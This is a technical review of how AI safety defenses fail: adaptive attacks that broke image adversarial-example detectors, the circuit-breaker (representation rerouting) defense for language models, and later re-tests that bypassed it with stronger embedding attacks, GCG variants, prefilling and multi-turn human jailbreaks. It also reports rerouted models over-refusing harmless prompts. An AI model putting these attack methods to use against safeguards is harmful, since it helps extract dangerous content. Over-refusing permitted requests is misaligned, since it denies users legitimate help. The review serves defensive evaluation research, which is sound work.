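Metzen and colleagues had already found this weakness. When an attack followed both the classifier's and the detector's gradients, the detector's accuracy fell close to chance at some settings. They then trained a second version against such attacks, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. Carlini and Wagner describe training their copy of the detector on a fixed set of adversarial examples, so they tested the original version, not the hardened one.

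The statistics-based detector did so badly against an attack that didn't account for it that there was little point in testing one that did. Carlini and Wagner also report that the full chain wrongly flagged 92% of natural images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, but those figures are doubtful. They describe a chain that rejects an image if any stage flags it, which makes false alarms accumulate. Li and Li describe the opposite rule, in which the chain accepts an image if any stage clears it. The first-stage figures in the table are poor under either rule, but they come from small images, whereas Li and Li made their claim for ImageNet.

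The density detector helped on MNIST, where an attacker who knew about it had to nearly double the distortion, enough that people could begin to notice. On CIFAR-10 it failed completely. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had a higher density score than the photograph it came from, meaning that it looked more typical of its wrong class than the original did of the right one. Carlini and Wagner think the detector in effect compares an image with its nearest neighbors, which works for handwritten digits but works poorly for photographs.

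Feinman and colleagues' second score measures uncertainty by classifying the image many times, with random units in the network switched off, and checking how much the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first aware attack used a merged classifier like $G$, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. The merged function was hard to optimize, so they searched for images that many random versions of the network would all mislabel in the same way. That attack succeeded 98% of the time, so the first result had made the detector look much stronger than it was. On CIFAR-10 the second attack needed about five times the usual distortion, though the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defenses that they hadn't completely broken.

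### Traces of the attack

Another of the ten detectors shows the common failure most plainly, even though it works on pixels. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had noticed that adversarial digits contain certain patterns that are almost absent from natural digits. Carlini and Wagner traced these patterns to the image border. MNIST digits are centered on a black background, so the border pixels are nearly always zero. A typical attack changes them slightly because nothing in the attack prevents this, and the detector was picking up those changes. An attacker can leave the border unchanged and still get the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

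The hidden-layer detectors had a similar but less obvious flaw. They relied on features, either learned or chosen by their designers, that separated clean images from the output of particular attacks. But an image is misclassified whenever a wrong class has the largest logit, which does not require odd filter statistics or a low density. Earlier attacks produced these oddities because they were not designed to avoid them.

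A more basic problem is that the classifier computes its label from the same activations the detector reads. If an attacker can make a cat's activations match those of a real photograph of a dog, the classifier will label the cat "dog", and a detector that reads only that layer can't distinguish the two images. Sara Sabour and colleagues published an attack of this kind before any of these three detectors appeared. Li and Li cite it but didn't test against it. Tramèr and colleagues later used it on several detectors, and reduced one defense built on generative models to 1% accuracy by copying the class scores of clean images.

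An attacker with a small perturbation budget may not be able to get a close enough match, and the density detector exploited roughly this limit on MNIST. Detection may therefore still be possible. Carlini and Wagner claimed only that they knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural images.

### Why detection is about as hard as classification

Florian Tramèr later proved, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021), that a robust detector can in principle be turned into a classifier that is robust to perturbations half as large. This is a reason to doubt that detection is easier than classification.

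Suppose a detector labels a clean image correctly and, for every version altered by at most 8/255, either gives the right label or rejects it. An attacker then changes the image by at most 4/255. A new classifier built from the detector uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the altered image. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches the images within 4/255 of the altered one until it finds one that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for that image.

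The search always finds an image, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. The label it returns is always correct. Any image it finds is at most 4/255 from the altered image, which is at most 4/255 from the original. That puts it within 8/255 of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label. Error-correcting codes work the same way. If you send every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

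However, the construction is useless as a defense because it requires finding the right image among too many candidates to check. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and each can take up to nine values within four steps of its current one, which gives around $10^{2931}$ candidates. Gradient methods aren't guaranteed to find the right one.

It is still useful for judging claims, because it needs no extra training data, and robust classifiers seem to be limited more by training data than by computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack on the training images and still do much worse on new ones. A detector that implies a classifier far more robust than the state of the art would therefore be very surprising, even if that classifier were too slow to run.

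Tramèr checked 14 published detectors this way. The results for 12 of them implied such a breakthrough, though none of their papers had claimed one. One paper reported at least 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with a Euclidean norm of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, when the best known classifier had 30%. The gap was much smaller for Feinman and colleagues' detector, whose results implied 43% accuracy when the best known was 36%.

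The check can miss bad detectors. The Odds Are Odd passed because it claimed 66% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the detector's robust accuracy to 0%.

The theorem also doesn't show that any particular detector fails. Tramèr acknowledges that a detector whose results imply a breakthrough might be a real breakthrough, though he thinks a flawed evaluation is more likely. Detection could also still be easier than classification in practice, because a fast detector only guarantees a slow classifier. The best evidence on this point comes from defenses with mathematically proven accuracy, whose results fit the theorem's prediction well. One classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a separate, efficient detector had 37% at 8/255.

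The proof depends on a distance measure in which two small steps add up to at most one larger step. Tramèr notes that the proof doesn't apply to attacks that paste a patch onto an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size lacks this property. It applies even less to jailbreaks, which have no limit on the size of the change that the proof could halve.

### Detecting an attack and detecting harm

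All of these detectors looked for signs that someone had tampered with an image, since no label is harmful in itself. Circuit breakers and the probes that Zou and colleagues trained instead act on activations associated with harmful content. An attacker on an image classifier can remove the traces that an older attack left and still get the wrong label, but someone who wants harmful text from a language model can't remove the harm without giving up what they wanted. Because of this difference, the failures of 2017 don't automatically carry over.

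But the defense acts on activations that accompanied harmful text in its training data, not on the harm itself, and those activations could turn out to be as incidental as the gray specks around the digits. The density detector's failure on CIFAR-10 is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its designers expected the last hidden layer to capture what a picture showed, but for most adversarial images that layer's activations matched the classifier's wrong label.

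## Circuit breakers: the method and the robustness first reported

In June 2024, Zou and colleagues at Gray Swan AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published representation rerouting, which retrains a language model so that harmful text no longer produces the activations it once did. Feinman and colleagues had only measured their image classifier's activations, without changing the classifier. Zou and colleagues argue that because a language model produces its answer token by token, an attacker has to stay in control for the whole answer, and the defense gets a new chance to interrupt at every step.

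### Two sets of training text

The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text. The researchers had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers in many categories, then discarded any that overlapped too closely with HarmBench's standard requests. The retain set contains text on which the model's behavior should not change, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

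The researchers applied the method to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Mistral has little refusal training and complied with 57.8% of plain harmful requests. Llama-3 complied with only 12.4%, and its stronger refusals complicated the training. When a model is about to refuse a harmful request, it doesn't have the activations that the researchers wanted to reroute. For Llama-3, they therefore removed the harmful requests from training text and kept the harmful answers, which puts the model in roughly the state it would be in after an attack had bypassed its refusals. Adding this text lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

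They also added examples of refusals to Llama-3's retain set to preserve the model's existing refusals. Without these examples, the average ASR was lower, at 0.6%, but the model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell from 8.0 to 7.7.

The rerouting penalty applies to both the user's and the assistant's text in the circuit-breaker set. Training therefore depends partly on how people word harmful requests, even though the method's developers present it as a defense that only needs to cover harmful outputs.

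### The two losses

Training adds adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, to layers 0 through 20 of the original network and updates only those weights. It compares the model's representations at layers 10 and 20 with those of the frozen copy.

For harmful text, let $r$ be the frozen copy's representation and $r'$ the trained model's. The rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{r \cdot r'}{\|r\|\,\|r'\|}\right)$$

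The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $r$ is (1, 0). If $r'$ is (0.8, 0.6), the cosine and the loss are both 0.8, and training increases the angle between the vectors. If $r'$ is about (−0.1, 0.995), the cosine is −0.1 and the loss is 0, so the loss does not push $r'$ any further. The cosine depends only on direction, so the loss does not limit the length of $r'$.

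For text from the retain set, the loss is the ordinary distance between the two representations, $\mathcal{L}_r = \|r - r'\|_2$. This one does depend on length, so the trained model has to match the original in both respects. The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama-3, and $T$ is 150. The two weights always add up to $\alpha$, but the balance between them changes. For Llama-3, with a cosine of 0.8 on harmful text and a distance of 0.4 on harmless text, the numbers would be:

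| Point in training | Rerouting weight | Retain weight | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Halfway (step 75) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| End (step 150) | 5 | 5 | 6.0 |

Early on, training can change the model's harmful representations with almost no penalty. As the retain weight grows, training has to undo any damage to the harmless ones. The procedure takes 20 minutes on one A100, a data-center graphics processor.

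The researchers also tried pushing harmful representations toward random directions. On Llama-3, two versions failed to converge, and a third gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, one of the versions that had failed to converge on Llama-3 had a lower ASR than the cosine loss (2.8% against 7.0%), but it reduced the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1. The researchers chose the cosine loss because it trained more reliably and preserved more of the models' abilities.

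### What changes inside the model

To check whether the training had the intended effect, Zou and colleagues gave the original and rerouted versions of Llama-3 the opening of a harmful answer and compared their representations token by token. At layer 5, below the layers that rerouting targets, the representations stayed similar. From layer 10 onward, their cosine similarity dropped sharply while the model was still reading the opening. The vectors also often grew much longer, although the training objective did not require this. The researchers suggest that a probe could detect the change, stop the answer and show a refusal.

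An example on Mistral was less clear-cut. The opening disguised a key word, and the defense took effect only after the model had started writing. Vectors in the later layers grew much longer, but the cosines, the quantity that training penalizes, fell only slightly. According to the researchers, late interruptions like this one are common under attack, and the model switches to meaningless text before it reveals anything harmful. They examined only a few examples this way, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it does.

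### Scores on HarmBench

The test followed the rules of *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which were designed to make results from different papers comparable. The model gives one 512-token answer to each test case, always choosing the most likely token. A language model fine-tuned for the job judges whether the answer carries out the harmful task or clearly tries to, so a failed attempt, such as code that doesn't run, still counts as a success for the attacker. Because each test case gets only one answer, the ASR doesn't measure what an attacker could gain by asking again and taking a less likely answer.

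The table gives the ASR in percent. The adversarially trained model is R2D2, a Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues trained against GCG, the automated attack that optimizes a short string of tokens.

| Attack | Mistral | Mistral, adversarially trained | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3 | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
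| AutoDAN (automated variations on written jailbreaks) | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-T (jailbreaks developed on another model) | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG (optimized suffix) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation into six languages | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling (attacker supplies the start of the answer) | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
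| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Direct change to activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

Rerouting cut the average attack success rate (ASR) by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3. The drop was largest for the attacks that worked best on the original models. On Llama-3, for example, the ASR of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%. Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins, so it gives little protection once an attacker has supplied the beginning. Rerouting trains the model to handle that situation.

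PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests against the rerouted Mistral, more than twice the average. Zou and colleagues report no error bars. They call the attacks unseen because none appeared in the training data, but they chose the method's settings by testing it against a fixed set of attacks on HarmBench's validation requests.

The Mistral scores show one of the warning signs from image classification, a black-box attack beating a white-box one. On the rerouted model, PAIR (black-box) scored 23.3% and the embedding attack (white-box) scored 15.7%, though the embedding attack did better on the original model. The embedding attack probably missed harmful outputs that a better search would have found. The comparison isn't exact, since PAIR rewrites the whole request and the embedding attack only adds 20 vectors to it. The Llama-3 scores don't show this reversal.

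### The cost to ordinary use

The rerouted models kept nearly all of their measured ability. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama-3. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama-3.

Wrongful refusals rose more noticeably. Mistral refused 3.4% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.0%, and Llama-3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%. The researchers point out that Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

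They contrast these costs with those of adversarial training. R2D2 scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench and refused 10.6% of the harmless requests. It resisted GCG slightly better than the rerouted Mistral did, as expected because it was trained against GCG, but TAP-T still succeeded 68.7% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues had already found that its protection was weaker against attacks unlike the one used in training. These results are a fair argument for a defense that isn't tied to one attack.

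The comparison of abilities is less fair. Mazeika and colleagues built R2D2 from Mistral's base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and suggest Zephyr 7B, made from the same base, as the natural comparison. They also measured an MT-Bench score of only 6.5 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, so the gap between it and R2D2 was 0.5 points in their tests but 1.6 in those of Zou and colleagues. The difference in computing time is easier to accept. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, though this included teaching the base model to follow instructions.

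### Attacks through images and tools

The researchers next tested rerouting on LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which accepts images as well as text. They retrained only its language model and left the part that processes images unchanged. They then attacked it using PGD with a perturbation limit of 32/255 and 1,000 steps. That limit is four times the one commonly used for color photographs, and Mądry and colleagues used only 20 steps on CIFAR-10.

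The test used 133 pairs of images and harmful requests, and people judged the answers. Under attack, the original model complied with 91.0% of the requests and the rerouted one with 14.3%, a relative reduction of 84%. Instructing the original model to avoid harmful answers reduced its compliance on unaltered images from 77.4% to 12.0%, but the attack raised it to 96.2%. Rerouting changed the scores on two tests of image understanding by no more than half a point.

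This result is one of the more informative in the paper because attacking pixels avoids the difficulty of searching over words. Zou and colleagues present it as a kind of robustness that image classifiers haven't achieved without a steep loss of accuracy. But the tasks differ, because an attack on a classifier has to push an image across a boundary between labels, while this attack had to get a whole harmful answer out of the model. The 14.3% figure also depends on an attack budget that someone who wants harmful text could ignore.

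Rerouting also reduced harmful compliance in models that can take actions, such as sending messages or opening web pages. The researchers wrote 100 requests for harmful actions and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge the responses. Llama-3's compliance fell from 58% to 8%. When they forced the model to begin its response with a tool call, which resembles prefilling, compliance fell from 82% to 14%. The model's score on a standard test of tool use rose slightly, from 74.8 to 76.0.

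### Cygnet

The strongest claims in the paper are about Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Cygnet's ASR was 0.0% in nine of the ten conditions listed in the table above and 7.9% under the embedding attack, for an average of 0.8%. Cygnet also scored higher than the original Llama-3 on MT-Bench (8.21 against 8.05) and on the six knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9 against 68.8).

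Zou and colleagues describe this as a reduction in harmful output of roughly two orders of magnitude. The averages, 38.1% and 0.8%, differ by a factor of about 48. Cygnet combines several methods, so we can't tell from its scores how much rerouting contributed. HarmBench has 400 text requests in total. Even if the researchers used all of them, and we treat them as a random sample, the reported zeros would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. That rate would be very low if an attacker had only one attempt, but many attackers can make thousands.

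Against the embedding attack, the closest equivalent to PGD on pixels, Cygnet did only slightly better than rerouting alone, which had an attack success rate of 9.6%.

### The limits of the claim, and the attacks that weren't adaptive

Zou and colleagues limit their claim to content that a model should never produce, which excludes attacks that only change an image's label. HarmBench suits this limit well because Mazeika and colleagues removed requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, such as writing encryption functions, which are useful for both security software and ransomware. The scores therefore provide little evidence about requests where the same answer could be harmless if given to one person and dangerous if given to another. In their own tests, Zou and colleagues also found weaker protection against kinds of harm that were missing from the circuit-breaker set.

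The tests were also limited to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. A real user can react to a refusal, break a task into parts or build up to a request over several messages. PAIR revises its requests in response to the model's answers, but each attempt is still a single message.

None of the attacks was adaptive in the sense of exploiting how rerouting works. The plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, TAP-T jailbreaks and translations were ready in advance and weren't adjusted to the defended model. Neither was the prefilling attack, which used generic openings that the researchers acknowledge are weaker than ones written for a particular request. PAIR, GCG, the embedding attack and the PGD attack on images did search against the defended model, but with objectives developed for ordinary models, which didn't take the rerouted layers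 into account. Carlini and Wagner had accounted for the defense when they attacked detectors, by merging the detector and the classifier into one network.

The embedding attack was the most demanding of the text attacks, and Zou and colleagues call its threat model unrealistically strong. They ran it for up to 500 steps but stopped once the loss was low enough, because answers sometimes became less coherent with further search. Stopping early makes sense for an ordinary model, but a low loss on a rerouted model doesn't guarantee a coherent answer, since the defense may interrupt the answer after the part that the loss measures.

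An ASR of 9.6% under this attack has two possible explanations. Rerouting may have removed the model's ability to write harmful text, in which case no input vectors could bring it back, or the ability may have remained and the search failed to reach it. For an image classifier, a low success rate without a perturbation budget would prove that the attack was faulty, but it doesn't prove this for a language model. A better search could distinguish between the two explanations, and within weeks Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reported a 100% ASR with a modified embedding attack.

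## The 2024 re-tests of circuit breakers with stronger gradient attacks

The 100% attack success rate that Schwinn and Geisler reported shows that models could still write harmful text after rerouting, and that the original embedding attack had failed to find it. But a better search accounts for only about half of the increase in success rate. The rest came from giving the attacker more answers to choose from.

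### Three changes to the embedding attack

Because the embedding attack has no perturbation budget, Schwinn and Geisler suspected that the original scores were too good, though they acknowledged that lessons from image classifiers might not carry over directly to language models. The original attack optimizes 20 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers in these models, so it can set about 82,000 numbers to any value.

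Schwinn and Geisler ran their attack on the rerouted models that Zou and colleagues had released. The original attack used plain gradient descent, in which the size of each step depends on the size of the gradient and on a constant called the learning rate. They found the attack very sensitive to this constant, because the search barely moves if the steps are too small and overshoots if they are too large. They switched to signed gradient steps like those in PGD, whose size does not depend on the size of the gradient. They also changed the vectors from which the search starts. They scored up to 20 generations per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was harmful. They did not tune any settings.

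The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Embedding attack | Generations scored per request | Mistral, rerouted | Llama-3, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| New optimizer and starting point | 1 | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| The same, counting any success | Up to 20 | 100 | 100 |

### Better search or more tries

On Llama-3, the new optimizer and starting point together added 42 percentage points, and the extra generations added another 48. On Mistral, each of these two steps added about 42 points. The split depends on the order of the changes, since extra generations might have added less to the original, weaker search.

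Zou and colleagues scored one answer per test case, so only the first increase corrects their figure using the same scoring method. By that method, the attack success rate on the rerouted Llama-3 was more than five times the published figure.

The 100% figure measures whether a request succeeds at least once in repeated tries, rather than on the first answer. This is a reasonable measure because an attacker can ask again and needs only one useful answer. It also shows that the requests that failed on the first answer still had a non-negligible chance of succeeding on another try. If the generations are independent, a request needs about a 14% chance of success on each try to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 20.

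Generating extra answers also takes very little compute. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured the compute used by several attacks and found that one optimization step of GCG takes as much as generating about 92 answers. An attacker who has already run 250 steps can therefore generate 50 answers with roughly the compute of another half step.

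They ran GCG for 250 steps on 100 HarmBench requests. On the rerouted Llama-3, the ASR was 2% with one generation and 11% with 50. On Llama 3.1, a slightly newer model without circuit breakers, it rose from 37% to 79%. The rerouted model remained much harder to attack even with 50 generations. The extra generations probably helped less than in Schwinn and Geisler's test because GCG had brought fewer requests close to success.

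Beyer and colleagues also found that the number of generations can change which model looks safer. With one generation, GCG succeeded on 20% of requests against Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and 37% against Llama 3.1. With 50 generations, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Comparing 9.6% after one try with 100% after 20 therefore exaggerates how wrong the original score was. The 100% should be compared with an undefended model's score after 20 tries.

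### Two readings of the result

Schwinn and Geisler's result looks a lot like the failures in image classification. Zou and colleagues had described embedding attacks as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities", and had presented rerouting as removing a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. Within weeks, Schwinn and Geisler raised the attack success rate above 50% without any new technique. Their first two changes were ordinary improvements to the search and exploited nothing particular to rerouting, so the original evaluation was weak even as a test of attacks not designed for this defense.

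However, the same attack also reaches 100% on the models without circuit breakers. This result shows that rerouting gives no measurable protection against an attacker with this much access and 20 tries, but because the attack defeats every model, it doesn't show whether rerouting makes weaker attacks harder. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call the threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary models.

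The published score was therefore inflated, and the claim that rerouting had removed the ability was wrong. Whether rerouting protects a model that accepts only text depends on how well it withstands attacks that produce text.

### Text attacks with a different target

The research group Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers* in July 2024, a few days after Gray Swan released its code and models. Many automated attacks search for an input that makes a model likely to begin its answer with a chosen opening, usually a stock phrase of agreement. To see how much the defense depends on that target, Confirm Labs tried other openings and called the rerouted model "moderately vulnerable" to them.

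A reader objected that the group had chosen the opening by trying several on one request, then reported success on that same request. The reader also thought that developers could easily train a model to resist other openings. tbenthompson, who co-wrote the post, replied that finding an opening was easy, since the fourth one he tried had worked. He added that he had never seen a model come close to resisting the whole range of possible openings.

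One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of complete robustness, but Zou and colleagues had not made that claim for rerouting. A single request also can't establish an attack success rate or show how much extra work the defense causes an attacker.

Confirm Labs also tested a white-box attack that uses the model's internal activations to guide its search. The group reported that the attack easily broke the rerouted model, even when the attack text had to read fluently. It rated this vulnerability "high" but gave no success rate in its summary. The attacker needs the weights to run the search, but the result is ordinary text that anyone could type, which makes this attack more relevant to deployed models than the embedding attack.

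According to tbenthompson, someone who only wants harmful text from an open model doesn't need white-box attacks, because fine-tuning the model is trivial. He sees these attacks mainly as a way for developers to test models that they will offer to the public without releasing the weights.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) later supplied the measurement missing from the dispute. Geisler had also worked on the July 2024 embedding re-test. The team ran GCG on 200 HarmBench requests with the usual suffix length and number of steps, and scored one answer per request. Standard GCG aims for a stock opening, but their version used a judge's ratings of the model's actual answers.

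| GCG aims for | Llama-3 | Llama-3, rerouted | Reduction from rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stock opening | 35% | 2% | 94% |
| Harmful answers, as rated by a judge | 73% | 23% | 68% |

Rerouting looked almost perfect against standard GCG but much weaker once the attack used a better objective. It still stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The 23% success rate is only a lower bound on what such an attack could achieve, because the researchers had limited computing power and didn't tune the attack for this defense.

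Their abstract gives a larger increase, from 2% to 50%. The 50% comes from a version of the attack that started from harmful answers found on the undefended model, and it covers only requests on which an attack on that model had succeeded. The rerouted model often began to repeat itself late in its answers, so some of the successes may have been less useful to an attacker than the original model's answers. The HarmBench judge doesn't penalize this repetition much, because it also counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success.

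A stock opening makes a poor target because a model can produce it and still not help. In one of Geisler and colleagues' examples, GCG made the target opening more than 60% likely on an undefended Gemma model, which then completed the answer harmlessly. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG mostly made undefended models refuse less often and did little to make the answers they did give more harmful. An attack that works by getting past refusals is badly suited to use against circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues designed to work after refusals have failed.

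### Whether rerouting masks gradients

Gradient masking might also explain the low scores on rerouted models, though these models lack the usual sources of shattered and stochastic gradients. A rerouted model is an ordinary network with some retrained weights. It has no rounding step and makes no random choices during its calculations.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues note that a network can have misleading gradients even when every step in it is differentiable. They reserve the term "obfuscated gradients" for defenses whose design necessarily masks gradients, and distinguish these from defenses that learn during training to make gradients point the wrong way. If rerouting masks gradients, it probably does so through what the model learns in training.

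The growth in vector length that Zou and colleagues observed is one possible cause. Llama-3 and Mistral rescale each vector to a standard size before the next block of the network processes it, so the block responds mainly to the vector's direction. A sideways change of length 1 turns a vector of length 10 by about 6 degrees, but a vector of length 100 by only 0.6 degrees. Longer vectors could therefore shrink the gradient that reaches the attacker. But the layers that lengthen a vector may also magnify the attacker's changes to it, which would cancel this effect.

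The embedding re-test is consistent with this idea but doesn't confirm it. The original attack worked well on ordinary Llama-3 but poorly on the rerouted version, until Schwinn and Geisler switched to an optimizer that ignores the gradient's size and changed the starting point. We would expect this result if rerouting had distorted the gradient's size but left its direction usable, or if the original attack merely needed a different learning rate for a retrained model.

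In either case, the rerouted model's gradients were still useful, because the stronger attack followed them directly and didn't need a substitute like the one in BPDA. The attack also removed the warning sign in the original Mistral results, since the embedding attack now did much better than the black-box attack PAIR.

A poor target explains GCG's low scores better than masking does. Geisler and colleagues kept the same search method but changed the target, which raised the ASR on both the rerouted model and the undefended one. If masking had been the main obstacle on the rerouted model, changing the target should have helped much less there.

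Tracking the attack's loss would help distinguish the two explanations. If the loss falls but the answer is still harmless, the attack is optimizing the wrong objective. If the loss stays high, the next step is to look for low-loss inputs by other means, such as a gradient-free search or an attack computed on the original model and transferred to the rerouted one. If those methods find inputs that the gradient search missed under the same limits, the rerouted model is probably masking its gradients.

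At each step, GCG uses the gradient to propose changes to the text, then tests them and keeps the best. Geisler and colleagues replaced these proposals with random ones when attacking undefended Llama-3, and the attack became less successful, so the gradient was providing useful information. If the same replacement did not weaken the attack on the rerouted model, that would be strong evidence of masking.

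### Refusals of harmless prompts

Confirm Labs also found a drawback that the original paper had largely missed. Rerouting raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal (refusing requests that a model should answer). Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025, *OR-Bench*) generated the full set of 80,000 prompts automatically because prompts that reveal over-refusal are hard to write.

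Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller increase, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. After readers asked about the difference, tbenthompson ran five models on both datasets, using 200 WildChat requests. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | WildChat | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 5.5 | 4 |
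| Llama-3, rerouted | 9 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 | 1.5 |

His WildChat results broadly agree with those of Zou and colleagues, though the increase for the rerouted model is only seven requests. The rerouted model refused less than half as often as Claude 3 Opus on WildChat, but more than four times as often on OR-Bench.

He then read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused and concluded that most of the refusals had little to do with danger. For example, the Claude models declined to write stories about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification. The automatic judge also counted some ordinary answers as refusals. WildChat better shows how often an ordinary user would notice a problem, since few people write prompts like those in OR-Bench, but OR-Bench is better for measuring how well a model separates harmful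 requests from harmless ones that resemble them.

The rerouted model seems to treat too many requests as harmful. tbenthompson found that it refused a request for help with Covid because the user had asked for treatment "without breaking the law". He suggested that rerouting had made the model react more to particular words and less to the request as a whole. It can't be reacting only to English keywords, because rerouting also reduced the ASR of requests translated into other languages. Still, including harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in the retain set evidently didn't prevent over-refusal on OR-Bench.

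Another reader asked whether refusing suspicious-sounding requests was a flaw. tbenthompson answered that a developer chooses separately where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests and how hard it should be for an attacker to cross that line. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will resist more attacks for that reason alone. He thought the improvement from circuit breakers looked smaller once he took this into account, though he still called the paper "a major step forward in adversarial defense".

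To measure how much smaller, researchers would have to compare rerouting with another defense that refuses equally many harmless prompts. Zou and colleagues did this on WildChat by matching their probes' refusal rate to that of the rerouted models. When both refused 6.2% of prompts, the average ASR on Llama-3 over five tests was 3.1% with rerouting and 6.8% with the better probe. But if most refusals on WildChat have nothing to do with harm, two defenses can have the same refusal rate there and differ widely on borderline prompts. A fairer comparison would set the probe's threshold so that it refuses 38.5% of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench, as rerouting does.

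## Human multi-turn attacks and the 2025 re-test of twelve defenses

The 2024 re-tests left open whether rerouting gets some of its protection from misleading gradients. Human attackers don't use gradients, so gradient masking can't stop them. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had professional red-teamers, who test models by trying to make them misbehave, hold conversations with four defended models.

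### The red-teamers and their limits

Most of the red-teamers, who worked for Scale AI, had already tested at least three leading language models before release. All had university degrees, and a few had some background in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. They couldn't see the model's weights or output probabilities, supply the start of an answer or edit the model's earlier replies. They could choose among three settings for how random the answers were.

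Each defense was tested on 240 HarmBench requests. One red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. If the answer was only partly harmful, a second red-teamer started from scratch with another 30 minutes. A third could try if a reviewer rejected a claimed success, but no request was attacked for more than 90 minutes in total. An attack counted as a success only if the red-teamer, a human reviewer and finally GPT-4o all accepted it. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the successes that people had approved, so the attack success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

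All four defenses started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two were rerouting and Cygnet. The third, latent adversarial training (LAT), trains a model against changes to its activations. The fourth, DERTA, teaches a model to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer. Li and colleagues also ran six automated single-message attacks on the three defenses with public weights. The table gives the ASR in percent.

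| Defense | People, over several turns | Any of six automated attacks | Best single automated attack | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerouting | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | Not run | Not run | 16.5 |

Rerouting resisted human attackers better than the other three defenses did, and the paper's headline success rate of over 70% doesn't apply to it. Human attackers still succeeded against rerouting about six times as often as the automated attacks combined.

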